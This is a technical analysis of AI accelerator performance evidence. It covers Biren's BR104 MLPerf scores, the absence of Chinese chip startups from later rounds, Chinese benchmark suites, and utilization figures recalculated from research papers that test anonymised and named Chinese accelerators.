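MLCommons also sorts systems by availability. Customers must be able to buy or rent everything in an "available" system. A "preview" system has to qualify as available by the next round, and a third category covers experimental and internal hardware. Nvidia's H100 first appeared as a preview system.

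False scores are hard to hide because each closed result links to the submitter's code and system details, and other submitters, including direct rivals, can examine it before publication. Business Wire's *MLPerf results show advances in machine learning inference* (2022), which announced the round that included Biren's results, calls the suites open-source and peer-reviewed.

Vendors spend a lot of effort tuning for the models MLPerf tests, so a customer with a different model will usually get less out of the chip. Vendors also choose which tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different models, scenarios and system sizes in the April 2026 round, so their results are only partly comparable.

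### Biren's two scores

Biren entered the closed data-centre division of Inference v2.1, which MLCommons published on 8 September 2022. Its system was an Inspur NF5468M6 server with eight 300-watt BR104 cards, according to ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware*. In a statement that Russell reproduces, Biren gives offline scores of 424,600 images per second on ResNet-50 and 22,100 samples per second on BERT-Large at the 99.9% target.

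Lenovo's *Marching on with MLPerf, Breaking Some Records While Attempting New Ones* lists 318,162 images per second on ResNet-50 among the company's wins for servers with eight A100s. The result is a good baseline for Biren's because the A100s were in the same plug-in card format and the win shows they were not badly tuned.

| Offline test | Eight BR104s | Per BR104 | Per A100 | BR104 relative to A100 |
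|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images per second) | 424,600 | 53,100 | 39,800 | 1.33 |
| BERT-Large, 99.9% target (samples per second) | 22,100 | 2,760 | not found | about 1.7 (estimated) |

The BERT-Large estimate is based on two other entries, which ran A100s at the easier 99% target. Alibaba got 107,060 samples per second from 32 A100s, or about 3,350 each, and Inspur got 75,000 from a server with 24, or about 3,130 each (AIwire, 2022). If the A100 had to switch from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers for the stricter target and its speed halved, each card would have managed roughly 1,600, and the BR104 would have been about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Gwennap's *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, which reports that the BR104 beat the A100 on both models.

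That switch is likely, because Nvidia presents the H100's ability to reach the 99.9% target in an 8-bit format as an advance over 16-bit arithmetic. But the halving is an assumption, so the ResNet-50 ratio is the more reliable of the two.

Inspur's entry also shows why results need to be divided by the number of cards. Its server set the round's record for BERT, yet each of its A100s was slightly slower than each of Alibaba's. Nvidia notes in a footnote to its own results that speed per GPU is not a primary metric of MLPerf. But the division is fair for these two models, because each card can process its own images or questions without exchanging data with the others.

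### Scores against ratings

The BR104 is rated at 512 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic and the A100 at 312, a ratio of 1.64. The ratio is the same at INT8, the usual format for ResNet-50, where the ratings are 1,024 and 624 TOPS. The BR104 was actually 1.33 times as fast as the A100, so the fraction of its rated peak that it reached was about 81% of the fraction the A100 reached.

That fits Biren's chart from a few weeks earlier, which put its larger chip, the BR100, at 2.5 times the A100's performance on ResNet-50. The BR104 has half the BR100's arithmetic units, so the chart implies a factor of about 1.25 for it, and it did slightly better than that under MLPerf's rules. The chart left out most of the test settings, so the MLPerf result supports Biren's claim but doesn't strictly confirm it.

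The ResNet-50 score can also give an absolute utilization. One image takes about 8.2 billion operations:

53,100 images per second × 8.2 billion operations = 435 TOPS

This is a little over 42% of the BR104's INT8 peak, compared with 52% for Nvidia's A100 by the same calculation. The A100 therefore had most of the same shortfall from its rated speed.

*AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2021) converted earlier benchmark scores from many vendors in a similar way and found that almost all the chips used more than 20% of their peak. The BR104 appears to do far better, but the two figures may be based on different ways of counting operations. The survey lists a Qualcomm chip at 31 TOPS for 7,807 images per second on a close relative of ResNet-50, or about 4 billion operations per image. This suggests that the survey counted a multiplication and its addition as one operation instead of the usual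 two. By that count, the BR104 would use 21% of its peak.

BERT-Large is harder to convert because the work per sample depends on the length of the text. The model has about 300 million parameters in its main layers, and the test allows up to 384 tokens. If every sample had the full length, 2,760 samples per second would need about 640 TFLOPS, or 125% of the BR104's 16-bit (BF16) peak. Biren must have used 8-bit numbers for some of the work, skipped the blank tokens that pad short texts, or both.

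The performance-per-watt comparison depends on the version of the A100. Gwennap says the BR104 uses less power than either Nvidia chip, based on its 300-watt limit. That is right for the 400-watt A100, but the plug-in version, which Lenovo used, also has a 300-watt limit. MLCommons measures power only if the submitter asks for it, and it measures the whole system at the wall socket rather than checking a chip's stated limit.

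Gwennap also reports that the BR104 was slower than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* suggests that a BR100 twice as fast as the BR104 would have beaten the H100 on ResNet-50. This is plausible because ResNet-50 splits easily between two dies, but it remained an extrapolation. The H100's software was also new, and Nvidia expected the GPU's scores to rise.

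### What two small models can establish

The scores show that in 2022 Biren had working chips in a commercial server, with software good enough to meet strict accuracy targets at high speed. Many chip startups never demonstrate this publicly. The scores also support Biren's rated arithmetic performance, if it is reduced by about a fifth for comparison with the A100.

Neither model needs much memory bandwidth. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, which take up 25 MB in 8 bits and can stay in a large cache. BERT-Large is bigger, but in the offline test it reuses each weight for many tokens, as prefill does. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the BR104 has only 41% of the A100's. It could therefore be less than half as fast as the A100 at generating text, even though it was a third faster on ResNet-50.

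The 2022 scores also didn't depend on the links between cards, so they don't help predict how well the BR104 would run a model too large for one card. One such model is Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was part of MLPerf by 2024. Its weights take up 140 GB in BF16, so they would need at least five BR104s or two 80 GB A100s. Those cards would have to exchange results for every token, and links are a weak point of the BR104.

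Biren also skipped the object detection, speech recognition, medical imaging and recommendation models, four of the six in the round. It may not have finished the kernels for them, or its results may have been poor. Gwennap treats Nvidia's full set of scores as a sign that its software is complete. By the same reasoning, Biren's two scores suggest that its software still supported few kinds of models.

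A vendor's first MLPerf results are usually its weakest. Lenovo's A100 servers improved between rounds on the same hardware, which the company attributed to better software and drivers. The best score on Llama 2 70B rose 3.3-fold in a year, though part of that came from newer chips. Biren has no known second entry, so there is no way to tell how much the BR104 improved.

Inspur submitted results for four BR104s under its own name in the same round. Because it made the server, it was a partner rather than an independent tester, but it did put its own reputation behind the chip.

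### Rounds after 2022

Evidence on who took part later varies in quality:

- **Inference v5.0 (April 2025):** AIwire (2025) names all 23 submitters. None is a Chinese GPU startup.
- **Inference v5.1 (September 2025):** The five newly available accelerators came from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).
- **Inference v6.0 (April 2026):** The accelerators came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, according to taekim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.
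- **Inference v6.1 (September 2026):** Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, leads with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system and an entry with 512 AMD chips.
- **Training v6.0 and v6.1 (June and November 2026):** Nvidia led every test in June, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). In November it used up to 10,240 GPUs and Google kept pace, according to Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

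This rules out an entry in v5.0 and makes one in v6.0 very unlikely. The evidence is weaker for the other rounds, because headlines about the largest systems could leave out a small entry, and none of these lists covers 2023 or 2024.

The number of other Chinese participants also fell. Business Wire lists Alibaba, H3C, Inspur, Nettrix and Lenovo among the contributors in 2022, but by v5.0 only Lenovo was left. These companies had mostly submitted results for servers with Nvidia chips, so the weakness of Chinese accelerators can't explain why the others stopped.

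### Possible reasons for the absence

The usual explanations are guesses about motives, with some circumstantial evidence behind them.

Sanctions as an explanation fit Biren best. The US tightened its export rules in October 2022, a month after the scores came out, and Biren's supply from TSMC was soon in doubt. A company that may not be able to make more chips has little reason to advertise them, and would struggle to keep a system in the "available" category. In October 2023 the US also put Biren and Moore Threads on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to them. The listing could make a company and a benchmark's organizers wary of working together, though it doesn't forbid the company from publishing a score.

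Some people suspect that the startups fear benchmark results would draw attention from US officials. That fear would be reasonable, because SemiAnalysis called for restrictions on the BR104 soon after its debut. However, officials didn't need benchmark scores to apply the October 2022 rules, because they could use a chip's specifications, and the startups have kept publishing ratings.

An unflattering comparison is another plausible reason. On Llama 2 70B, Nvidia reported 11,264 tokens per second for one B200, the H100's successor, which was 3.7 times the H100's speed. If Moore Threads' S5000 were half as fast as an H100 on that test, it would get about 13% of the B200's score. That speed could be respectable to a Chinese buyer with no access to a B200, but it would still look very poor in the results table.

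The effort of tuning for each new model probably matters as well. Kanter (2026) says in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* that the round introduced five new models and updated a sixth. The choice of models is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because MLPerf now includes DeepSeek-R1 for inference and DeepSeek-V3 for training, and Chinese vendors have good reason to tune for both anyway.

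Absence from MLPerf is only weak evidence that a chip is slow. *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (Russell, 2022), published five months before Biren's debut, reported that MLPerf struggled to attract chip suppliers of any nationality. Google entered no chip in Inference v5.1 and did not enter its newest one in v6.0. AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test in v6.0 but included it in September, according to *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026).

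### Chinese test suites

FlagPerf is the closest Chinese counterpart to MLPerf. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, develops it with chipmakers and software teams. According to SourcePulse's profile of the project, FlagPerf includes more than 30 models and 80 training examples, which can run on one card, one server or several servers.

FlagPerf is stricter than MLPerf about tuning. Vendors may adjust only what relates to running the model on their hardware, such as batch size and communication between chips. A FlagPerf speed should therefore be closer to what an ordinary customer would get. The suite also covers whether the chip produces correct results, how much of its resources it uses and how well it works with common software. It is weak on response times because it tests only offline batches, and it doesn't evaluate whole clusters.

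BAAI publishes FlagPerf's test code, so anyone with the hardware can repeat a run. But FlagPerf is mostly a toolkit, with no regular rounds that compare every vendor's results. Its support for IxRT, Iluvatar CoreX's inference engine, shows that at least one of the six startups has made its software compatible with FlagPerf, but doesn't indicate how fast the company's GPUs are.

Huawei, which isn't one of the startups, has been more open about taking part. MindSpore's *Ascend AI Works with FlagOpen to Promote Foundation Model Ecosystem Innovation* says that Huawei's Ascend hardware ran ResNet-50 under FlagPerf and calls the performance excellent. That praise is hard to use as evidence because it comes from the chip's own side. Comparing the result with the BR104's would require the images per second, the number of cards and the accuracy.

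BAAI now includes FlagPerf in FlagOS, an open-source software stack for running models on chips from many makers. FlagOS was also part of a 2026 verification of training on Chinese hardware.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests AI chips and software. Its assessments generally certify whether a named product meets a standard. A pass can reassure a buyer that a chip runs a given model, but an analyst can't calculate tokens per second from it.

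Academic suites explain their methods much better, but most of their public results are old. BenchCouncil, an organisation with close ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed AIBench with many universities and companies. *AIBench Training* (Tang, Gao et al., 2020) describes the training half. BenchCouncil's published rankings date from 2019 and 2020, when Moore Threads had barely started. One covers eight GPUs on six inference tasks. Another, for supercomputers, takes its data from published papers and marks it as unverified.

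The supercomputer ranking deals with accuracy in an unusual way. MLPerf treats it as a threshold, while BenchCouncil adjusts the speed:

valid FLOPS = FLOPS × (achieved accuracy ÷ target accuracy)⁵

The target for image recognition is 76.3%. A system that trains a model to 75.3% loses about 6% of its score, and one that reaches 77.3% gains about 7%. Scoring this way avoids a sharp cut-off but, unlike MLPerf's closed division, lets a fast system make up for a slightly worse model.

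*AIPerf* (2020) tested two large clusters, one with Nvidia's V100 and one with Huawei's Ascend 910. Each server had eight accelerators, but the Huawei servers had a different processor and four times as much main memory, so the chips account for only part of any difference in the results.

ByteMLPerf, a suite from TikTok's owner ByteDance, covers what a large customer wants to know about a chip. It tests whole models, including language models, and separately tests single operations such as matrix multiplication and communication between chips. It also checks how many models a chip's compiler can handle, which is often a buyer's first problem. The project's vendor list includes chips from Intel, Habana, Graphcore, Stream Computing and Moffett, but none from the six startups, and it gives ratings rather than scores.

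A matrix-multiplication test of this kind, run by a customer, would be especially useful because it would measure the chip's real arithmetic speed separately from the quality of its software for whole models. The best-documented result for any of the startups is still the S4000's 86% of peak, which Moore Threads reported on its own blog.

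## Tests by research laboratories on shared clusters

A few Chinese laboratories run the same model on accelerators from several makers. Most of these laboratories are developing software that lets different chips train one model together, so they need to know how fast each chip is on its own. These baseline speeds are some of the best outside evidence on Chinese accelerators, but the researchers usually replace the chips' names with letters.

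### One model on four chips

The most detailed test comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with about 100 billion parameters on 256 chips of one kind, then repeated the run with three other kinds. Every run used a batch size of 2 million tokens. The researchers call the chips A, B, C and D and give their 16-bit ratings mostly as ranges relative to Nvidia's A100.

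They don't give utilization figures, but the model's published dimensions are enough to calculate them:

- The attention part of each layer has about 151 million parameters.
- The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has about 906 million.
- The model has 96 layers, which makes 101.5 billion parameters.
- The tables that convert between words and numbers add 1.5 billion, for a total of about 103 billion.

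At 6 operations per parameter, each token takes about 0.62 trillion operations. Multiplying that by the tokens per chip per second gives the speed each chip delivered:

| Chip | 16-bit rating (TFLOPS) | Memory | Tokens per chip per second | Delivered TFLOPS | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 182 | 96 GB | 136.9 | 85 | 47% |
| B | 182 to 312 | 64 GB | 143.7 | 89 | 29% to 49% |
| C | under 156 | 32 GB | 46.2 | 29 | over 18% |
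| D | about 512 | 32 GB | 99.5 | 62 | 12% |

Chip D has 2.8 times chip A's rating but ran this job at 0.73 times chip A's speed.

Chip A did well relative to its rating. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports that A100s on European supercomputers delivered 157 to 201 TFLOPS each in most training runs, or 50% to 64% of their rating. H100s delivered 320 to 395, or 32% to 40%. Those figures count the arithmetic for attention, which would raise chip A's result to about 90 TFLOPS, or 49% of its rating. Chip A was therefore roughly half as fast as an A100, fairly close to the 58% implied by their ratings. Counted the same way, chip D delivered 65 TFLOPS, a third to two-fifths of an A100's speed, although its rating is 64% higher than the A100's.

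The comparison is rough because the European runs used different models and software.

### What slowed chip D

Tang and colleagues blame chip D's small memory and slow communication. Chips A and D each held one sixty-fourth of the model, or about 1.6 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, that would take up 26 GB. By default, the laboratory's software splits some of this data among the four copies of the model, which reduces it to about 11 GB per chip. That left about 85 GB for intermediate results on chip A and only about 21 GB on chip D.

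Chip D therefore had to move data to the server's main memory during training. It also relied more heavily on tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips that must exchange partial results before continuing. Chip D's layers were split eight ways and chip A's four ways. Chips B and C recomputed activations instead of moving data out, and chip A needed neither measure.

Pipeline idle time probably does not explain chip D's slow training steps. If each small batch was a single text of 4,096 tokens, chip D's eight stages would have left it idle about 5% of the time, compared with about 10% for chip A's 16 stages. A training step took chip D about 80 seconds, although the arithmetic would have taken less than 10 seconds at its rated peak.

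Poor settings are another possible explanation. The laboratory's aim was to show that mixed clusters work well, and slow baselines make a mixed cluster look better. Its measure of success divides the mixed cluster's speed by the sum of the separate speeds:

- Chips A, B and C together reached 109% of that sum.
- With chip D added, the cluster reached 104%.

In both cases the batch grew in proportion to the number of chips. With the batch kept at 2 million tokens, the figures fell to 90% and 77%.

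The first pair of percentages allows a check on chip D's baseline. The 768 chips without D processed about 91,200 tokens per second, and the 1,024 chips with D processed about 113,800. Each chip D therefore added about 88 tokens per second, less than the 99.5 it processed on its own. If bad settings had held it back in the separate test, it would probably have done better in the mixed cluster, where the software gives chips with little memory the pipeline stages that need the least memory. This is only weak evidence that the settings were adequate, because coordinating a fourth kind of chip also takes time.

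Settings did affect speed in a mixed cluster of chips A and B. Each training step took 26% longer when the software divided the model evenly than when it matched each chip's share to its capabilities.

To check whether the chips calculate correctly, the laboratory also trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each chip and compared the loss, a measure of the model's error, with the loss on an A100. The average difference was 0.4% for chip A and 1.2% for chip D. All four chips were within the 1.5% limit, but 300 steps are far too few to show how small errors would build up over a full training run.

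### Is chip D Biren's BR104?

Chip D has the same rating and memory as Biren's BR104. It was also installed eight to a server, like the BR104s in Biren's MLPerf entry. No other startup chip with known figures matches Chip D. But Tang and colleagues don't name the maker, and the ratings of several chips from Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame are unknown, so the identification is probable at best.

The paper's background section also mistakenly gives the 512 TFLOPS rating to "Chip C". Its table of specifications puts chip C at less than half the A100's rating and chip D at 1.5 to 2 times that rating. The discussion of the results agrees with the table, since it attributes chip C's slowness to a low rating and describes chip D as having the highest peak. The error hardly affects the result, because chip D's utilization would be between 10% and 13% anywhere in the table's range.

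If chip D is the BR104, the BR104 used only 12% of its 16-bit peak on a large language model, compared with about 42% of its 8-bit peak on ResNet-50. The two results are compatible because ResNet-50 doesn't test memory capacity or the links between cards. A 100-billion-parameter model is close to the worst case for a card with 32 GB of memory, and the BR104 might do much better with a model a tenth of the size.

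The other three chips are harder to identify. Chip B has as much memory as MetaX's C500, but the C500's listed 128 TFLOPS is below chip B's range. That rating is doubtful, so the mismatch doesn't rule MetaX out. Chips A, B and C may also come from larger companies such as Huawei, in which case their results aren't direct evidence about the startups.

### Ant Group's five devices

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes training a large model "without premium GPUs". The model, Ling-Plus, has a mixture-of-experts architecture and 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of which are active for each token. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five hardware configurations.

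The team puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with its high-performance device, D, and at about 5.08 million yuan with a lower-specification system, a saving of 20%. It does not identify that system. Dividing the cost by the hourly price gives the chip-hours, and from those one can calculate utilization. Device D comes out at 21% of its 16-bit rating. For the others, the last column shows what each would have needed to achieve if it had done the cheaper run alone:

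| Device | 16-bit rating (TFLOPS) | Memory | Yuan per hour | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7.00 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.50 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10.00 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.50 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 36% |

Device C matches Nvidia's A100, E matches the H20, and D matches the H100 or its Chinese version, the H800. Only A and B look like chips from other makers, and neither matches a startup chip whose rating and memory are known. The 20% saving could therefore have come from cheaper Nvidia chips, so it is poor evidence about Chinese ones.

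Even if the cheaper system was Chinese, the saving would depend on prices as much as speed. Device A costs about a quarter as much per hour as device D, so it could be far slower and still train the model for less. A cost comparison helps a company decide what to rent, but estimating China's computing capacity requires knowing the speed.

In Ant's inference tests with Ling-Plus, sixteen units of device B generated 4,857 tokens per second, or about 304 each. Eight units of device E generated 6,569, or about 821 each. Device B has 82% of device E's rating but reached only 37% of its speed per unit. Part of the gap comes from the number format, because device E ran an FP8 version of the model and device B doesn't support FP8.

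Software also made a large difference. Those results used Flood, Ant's own inference program. With vLLM, a popular open-source alternative, device B was less than half as fast. But Flood also sped up the Nvidia devices, by a factor of 1.5 for the device matching the A100 on a smaller model and 2.4 for the one matching the H20 on Ling-Plus.

Moving between chips also caused problems. The Ling Team reports that some operations for mixture-of-experts models were missing or behaved differently on certain platforms, and that tiny differences in precision could add up to significant ones over a long run.

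### HETHUB and its slips

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested more chips in an older paper, *HETHUB*, measuring the MFU of five accelerators while training Llama 2 70B. The researchers came from the company Infinigence-AI, several universities and China Mobile's research institute. They name Nvidia and AMD but call the other three makers' chips A, B and C. These letters are unrelated to those in the other two papers.

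| Accelerator | MFU | Relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 56.4% | 100% |
| A | 45.3% | 80% |
| AMD | 38.9% | 69% |
| C | 35.3% | 63% |
| B | 28.8% | 51% |

The right-hand column shows how much to discount each chip's rating when comparing it with Nvidia's. Accelerator A made better use of its rating than AMD's chip did, so a chip from a lesser-known maker doesn't necessarily do worse on this measure. But the results are more than two years old, and newer software may have changed the chips' performance considerably.

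Xu and colleagues may have accidentally revealed who makes accelerators A and C. They write that accelerator C uses HCCL, the name of Huawei's communication library. They also twice describe a cluster of AMD chips and accelerator A as "AMD and More", where "More" could be a misspelling of "Moore", as in Moore Threads.

There is some evidence for this second guess. Accelerator A delivered 48 TFLOPS in a separate throughput test, and dividing that by its MFU gives a rating of about 106 TFLOPS. This is close to the rating of Moore Threads' S4000, which is probably 100 TFLOPS. If accelerator A is the S4000, it achieved nearly half its rating in a large cluster, which is a good result for Moore Threads.

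But the same calculation gives AMD's accelerators a rating of 241 TFLOPS, while the paper's introduction lists them at 383. The throughput and MFU tests may have used different numbers of chips, or the paper may contain another mistake. Either would make the 106 figure unreliable, so the identification is only plausible.

### Tests that name the chips

In March 2026 BAAI, the institute that develops FlagPerf, announced that it had verified training on six Chinese accelerators. Three were from startups covered here (Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads), and the others were from Cambricon, Hygon and Kunlunxin. *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (纯钧, 2026) reports that the tests used FlagOS, BAAI's own software stack, and covered three kinds of model and five clusters of about a thousand cards each. Some clusters contained one kind of chip and others a mixture.

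The published results are almost entirely qualitative, with no figures for tokens per second or utilization. Training a specified language model reportedly gave results very close to those on a leading international platform. MetaX's cluster reached an "international advanced level" of performance and precision, and Moore Threads' cluster completed the training of a model for robots.

The verification is still useful evidence that the chips work, because a thousand-card training run needs working links, a fairly complete set of kernels and hardware that doesn't fail too often. Many new chips would fail this test. But a chip running at 10% of its peak performance could pass as easily as one running at 50%.

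Moore Threads published its own account of the result, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026). In it, the company named the S5000 as its chip and called itself a core participant, but gave no speeds either.

*KernelGenBench*, also largely BAAI's work, gives results for named makers, but it tests how well AI systems write kernels for different chips. With one system, AutoKernel, 87% of the kernels were correct on Nvidia's hardware and only 25% on Iluvatar CoreX's. The gap is little evidence of how fast Iluvatar's chips are, but it suggests that a developer who relies on AI to move code from Nvidia's chips will have much more work left to do on Iluvatar's.

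More recent figures for the same kind of work look better. 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026) reports that BAAI's kernel-writing tool produced 765 new operations in one quarter. 416 of these (54%) were accurate on at least five Chinese chips and ran at 80% or more of the speed of the chips' native versions. The two results use different tools and operations, so comparing them doesn't measure progress on Iluvatar's chips. FlagOS 2.2 also made operations about 27% faster overall across ten makers' chips, so a laboratory test from a year earlier may understate what a chip can do now.

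*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a result for the MetaX C500, but it is hard to use. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a Shanghai site with ten servers, two of which contain C500s. Their company, KunlunMeta Research, promotes its own unit for measuring computing power. They list a difference of −30.9% between the C500's datasheet-based value and an "empirically calibrated" one. If the calibrated value is lower, the C500 delivers about 31% less than its datasheet implies, but the sign could also mean that the calibrated value is higher. They also say that nobody can reproduce the calibrated values from the makers' datasheets.

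*SpikingBrain* is a better example for such papers to follow, because it names MetaX's C550 and reports its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) beside that of an Nvidia A800. Academic researchers can evidently publish such a comparison, at least when the results are close.

### Why researchers hide the names

*KernelGenBench* covers six platforms but names only four, citing "commercial confidentiality requirements" for the other two. The Shanghai laboratory, Ant and the HETHUB researchers don't explain why they withhold names.

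Confidentiality agreements probably explain much of the shortage of published test results. Makers often give large customers early hardware and engineering help on condition that they keep their results private, and some software licences forbid users to publish benchmarks. Researchers may also not want to embarrass a supplier they will need again. Fear of US sanctions could be another reason, since a detailed account of a Chinese cluster might interest American officials, but there is no direct evidence for that.

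Without anonymity, some of these results would probably never have appeared, because a vendor would try hard to keep a figure like Chip D's 12% out of print. Researchers may also report a bad result more frankly if it can't damage a particular company, and a paper about scheduling software can support its claims without naming the makers.

The Shanghai laboratory gives speeds but mostly hides the ratings, while Ant gives exact ratings but no training speed for each device. Either paper would be far more useful if it included the kind of information the other gives, even if the names stayed hidden. Chip B's utilization could be 29% or 49%, and those figures would lead an analyst to opposite conclusions.

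Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct. Xu and colleagues claim that mixed clusters reached up to 97% of their theoretical maximum MFU. They calculate the maximum for a pair of servers, one with Nvidia chips and one with accelerator A, as a plain average of 56.4% and 45.3%. The average should give more weight to the chip with the higher rating. If that is the Nvidia chip, the true maximum is higher and the cluster fell further short of it, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing accelerator A's rating.

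Readers also cannot combine results across papers. Chip A in one paper, device A in another and accelerator A in the third appear to be three different chips, rated at 182, 370 and perhaps about 106 TFLOPS. Readers cannot tell whether a chip improved between tests, how old its software was, or whether several good results came from the same maker. This also disadvantages the makers, who cannot cite their good results or explain their bad ones.

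### Independence from the suppliers

These laboratories are more independent than the vendors but less independent than a reviewer who buys a gaming card. They need the makers' drivers, kernel libraries and often their engineers. Tang and colleagues' software uses the maker's own link to PyTorch, the most common framework for building AI models, whenever one exists. The Ling Team lists collaboration with hardware vendors as one requirement for training across different chips.

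Help from the chip's maker isn't necessarily a flaw, because buyers of large clusters get similar help, and a test without the maker's libraries would measure how well the laboratory writes kernels. Whether the laboratory can publish a bad result matters more. The Shanghai laboratory published one for chip D, but only without naming the chip.

BAAI has a more obvious conflict of interest because it develops FlagOS, the software it tests. A failed verification would have reflected badly on FlagOS as well as on the chip. BAAI also wants chipmakers to join the project, which covered 21 of them by October 2026.

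Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer and the founder of FlagOS, told 高 (2026), in the interview *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, that many chipmakers no longer have to follow the whole process of adapting a new model. Lin said they can wait for the FlagOS community to do the work, then publicize their support for the model once its developer releases it. An announcement of support from such a chipmaker and one from FlagOS may therefore rest on the same work, and an analyst shouldn't count them as two independent confirmations.

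The government also has a stake in the project. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单* lists projects proposed for support under a plan to speed up the adoption of FlagOS, including several that adapt models or robots to Chinese chips. Public money gives BAAI another reason to present the results favourably, though it doesn't make a measurement wrong.

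However, Lin also worked on *KernelGenBench*, which published the 25% figure under Iluvatar CoreX's name, so BAAI can evidently release an unflattering number about a partner. The figure would be stronger evidence of independence if it measured the chip's speed, since readers can blame this result on the AI system that wrote the kernels.

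## Utilization reported from training runs

Training speeds for named chips are known for only two of the six startups. MetaX's speeds come from a research paper with enough detail to recalculate most of them. Moore Threads publishes its own figures, and claims higher utilization than in most published runs on Nvidia's chips.

### SpikingBrain on MetaX's C550

*SpikingBrain*, first released in September 2025, describes two language models that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation trained on MetaX's C550 GPUs. For the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, the team took Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5-7B, replaced its standard attention with kinds that need less computation, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would take.

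Each C550 processed 1,558 tokens per second, for an MFU (the share of the rated peak that goes into useful training arithmetic) of 23.4%. Nvidia's A800 reached 25.8% in the same configuration. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links but the same 312 TFLOPS rating.

The two results are close, but both are low. A100s on European supercomputers mostly reached 50% to 64%, so most of the shortfall probably has little to do with MetaX's hardware. The configuration accounts for some of it. The team ran eight copies of the model, each in a pipeline of four chips, and split each copy's share of a training step into 32 small batches, which would leave the chips idle about 9% of the time. The unusual attention layers and the exchange of data between chips probably reduced utilization more than this idling did.

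The shared configuration also may not have been the best one for each chip. A four-stage pipeline helps fit a model into the C550's 64 GB of memory, but the A800, with 80 GB, might have reached a higher MFU with fewer stages. On the other hand, the MetaX chips ran older versions of PyTorch and of Triton, a language for writing kernels. The team also limited the kernels' block sizes and automatic tuning to keep the system stable, and reports that this reduced speed.

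### The rating behind the 23.4%

The paper doesn't give the rated peak that the team used, but the MFU formula can be run backwards:

rated peak = (6 × parameters × tokens per chip per second) ÷ MFU

Assuming Qwen2.5-7B has 7 billion parameters, each C550 delivered 65 TFLOPS, which implies a rated peak of 280 TFLOPS. Using the model's more exact count of 7.6 billion raises these figures to 71 and about 304 TFLOPS. The team must therefore have assumed a peak slightly below the A100's.

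That is more than twice the 128 TFLOPS that an unofficial database lists for MetaX's C500. A separate test in the paper's appendix shows that 128 can't be right for the C550. The team ran the 7-billion-parameter model on one chip without the backward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token:

| Length of text (tokens) | A100 (tokens per second) | C550 (tokens per second) | C550 relative to A100 |
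|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11,141 | 8,266 | 74% |
| 2,048 | 12,317 | 10,440 | 85% |
| 4,096 | 12,524 | 10,898 | 87% |
| 8,192 | 12,622 | 11,392 | 90% |
| 16,384 | 12,769 | 11,847 | 93% |

(The paper gives 77% for the first row, but its own speeds work out to 74%.)

In the last row, the C550 delivered about 166 TFLOPS, so its peak must be higher than that. If its peak is 280 TFLOPS, it reached 59% utilization in this test, close to the A100's 57%. Either the C550 is much faster than the C500 or the database is wrong about the C500.

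The appendix also compares single operations. The team timed the parts of a block of layers on both chips, always with 65,536 tokens in total but divided into texts of different lengths:

| Operation | C550's time compared with the A100's |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | about 6% shorter |
| Normalization | about 3% shorter |
| Sliding-window attention (each token looks back a fixed distance) | 6% shorter to 4% longer |
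| Linear attention (earlier tokens are compressed into a summary of fixed size) | 24% to 55% longer |
| Whole block | 1% shorter to 2% longer |

The speed of feed-forward layers depends on arithmetic throughput because they are mostly large matrix multiplications, while the speed of normalization depends on memory bandwidth because it does very little arithmetic per byte. The C550 seems to match the A100 in both respects and to lose time mainly on linear attention, where its kernels are less mature. Better software could recover much of that time.

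In this test, a single block supposedly takes about 7 seconds, which is odd because the other test implies that the whole model needs only about 5 seconds for the same number of tokens. The team may have added up several repetitions. The ratios between the chips would still be valid, because both chips were measured the same way.

In training, the A800's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) corresponds to about 80 TFLOPS, so the C550 ran at 81% to 88% of the A800's speed, depending on the parameter count. Treating the C550 as a slightly slower A100 would be reasonable for a model of this size.

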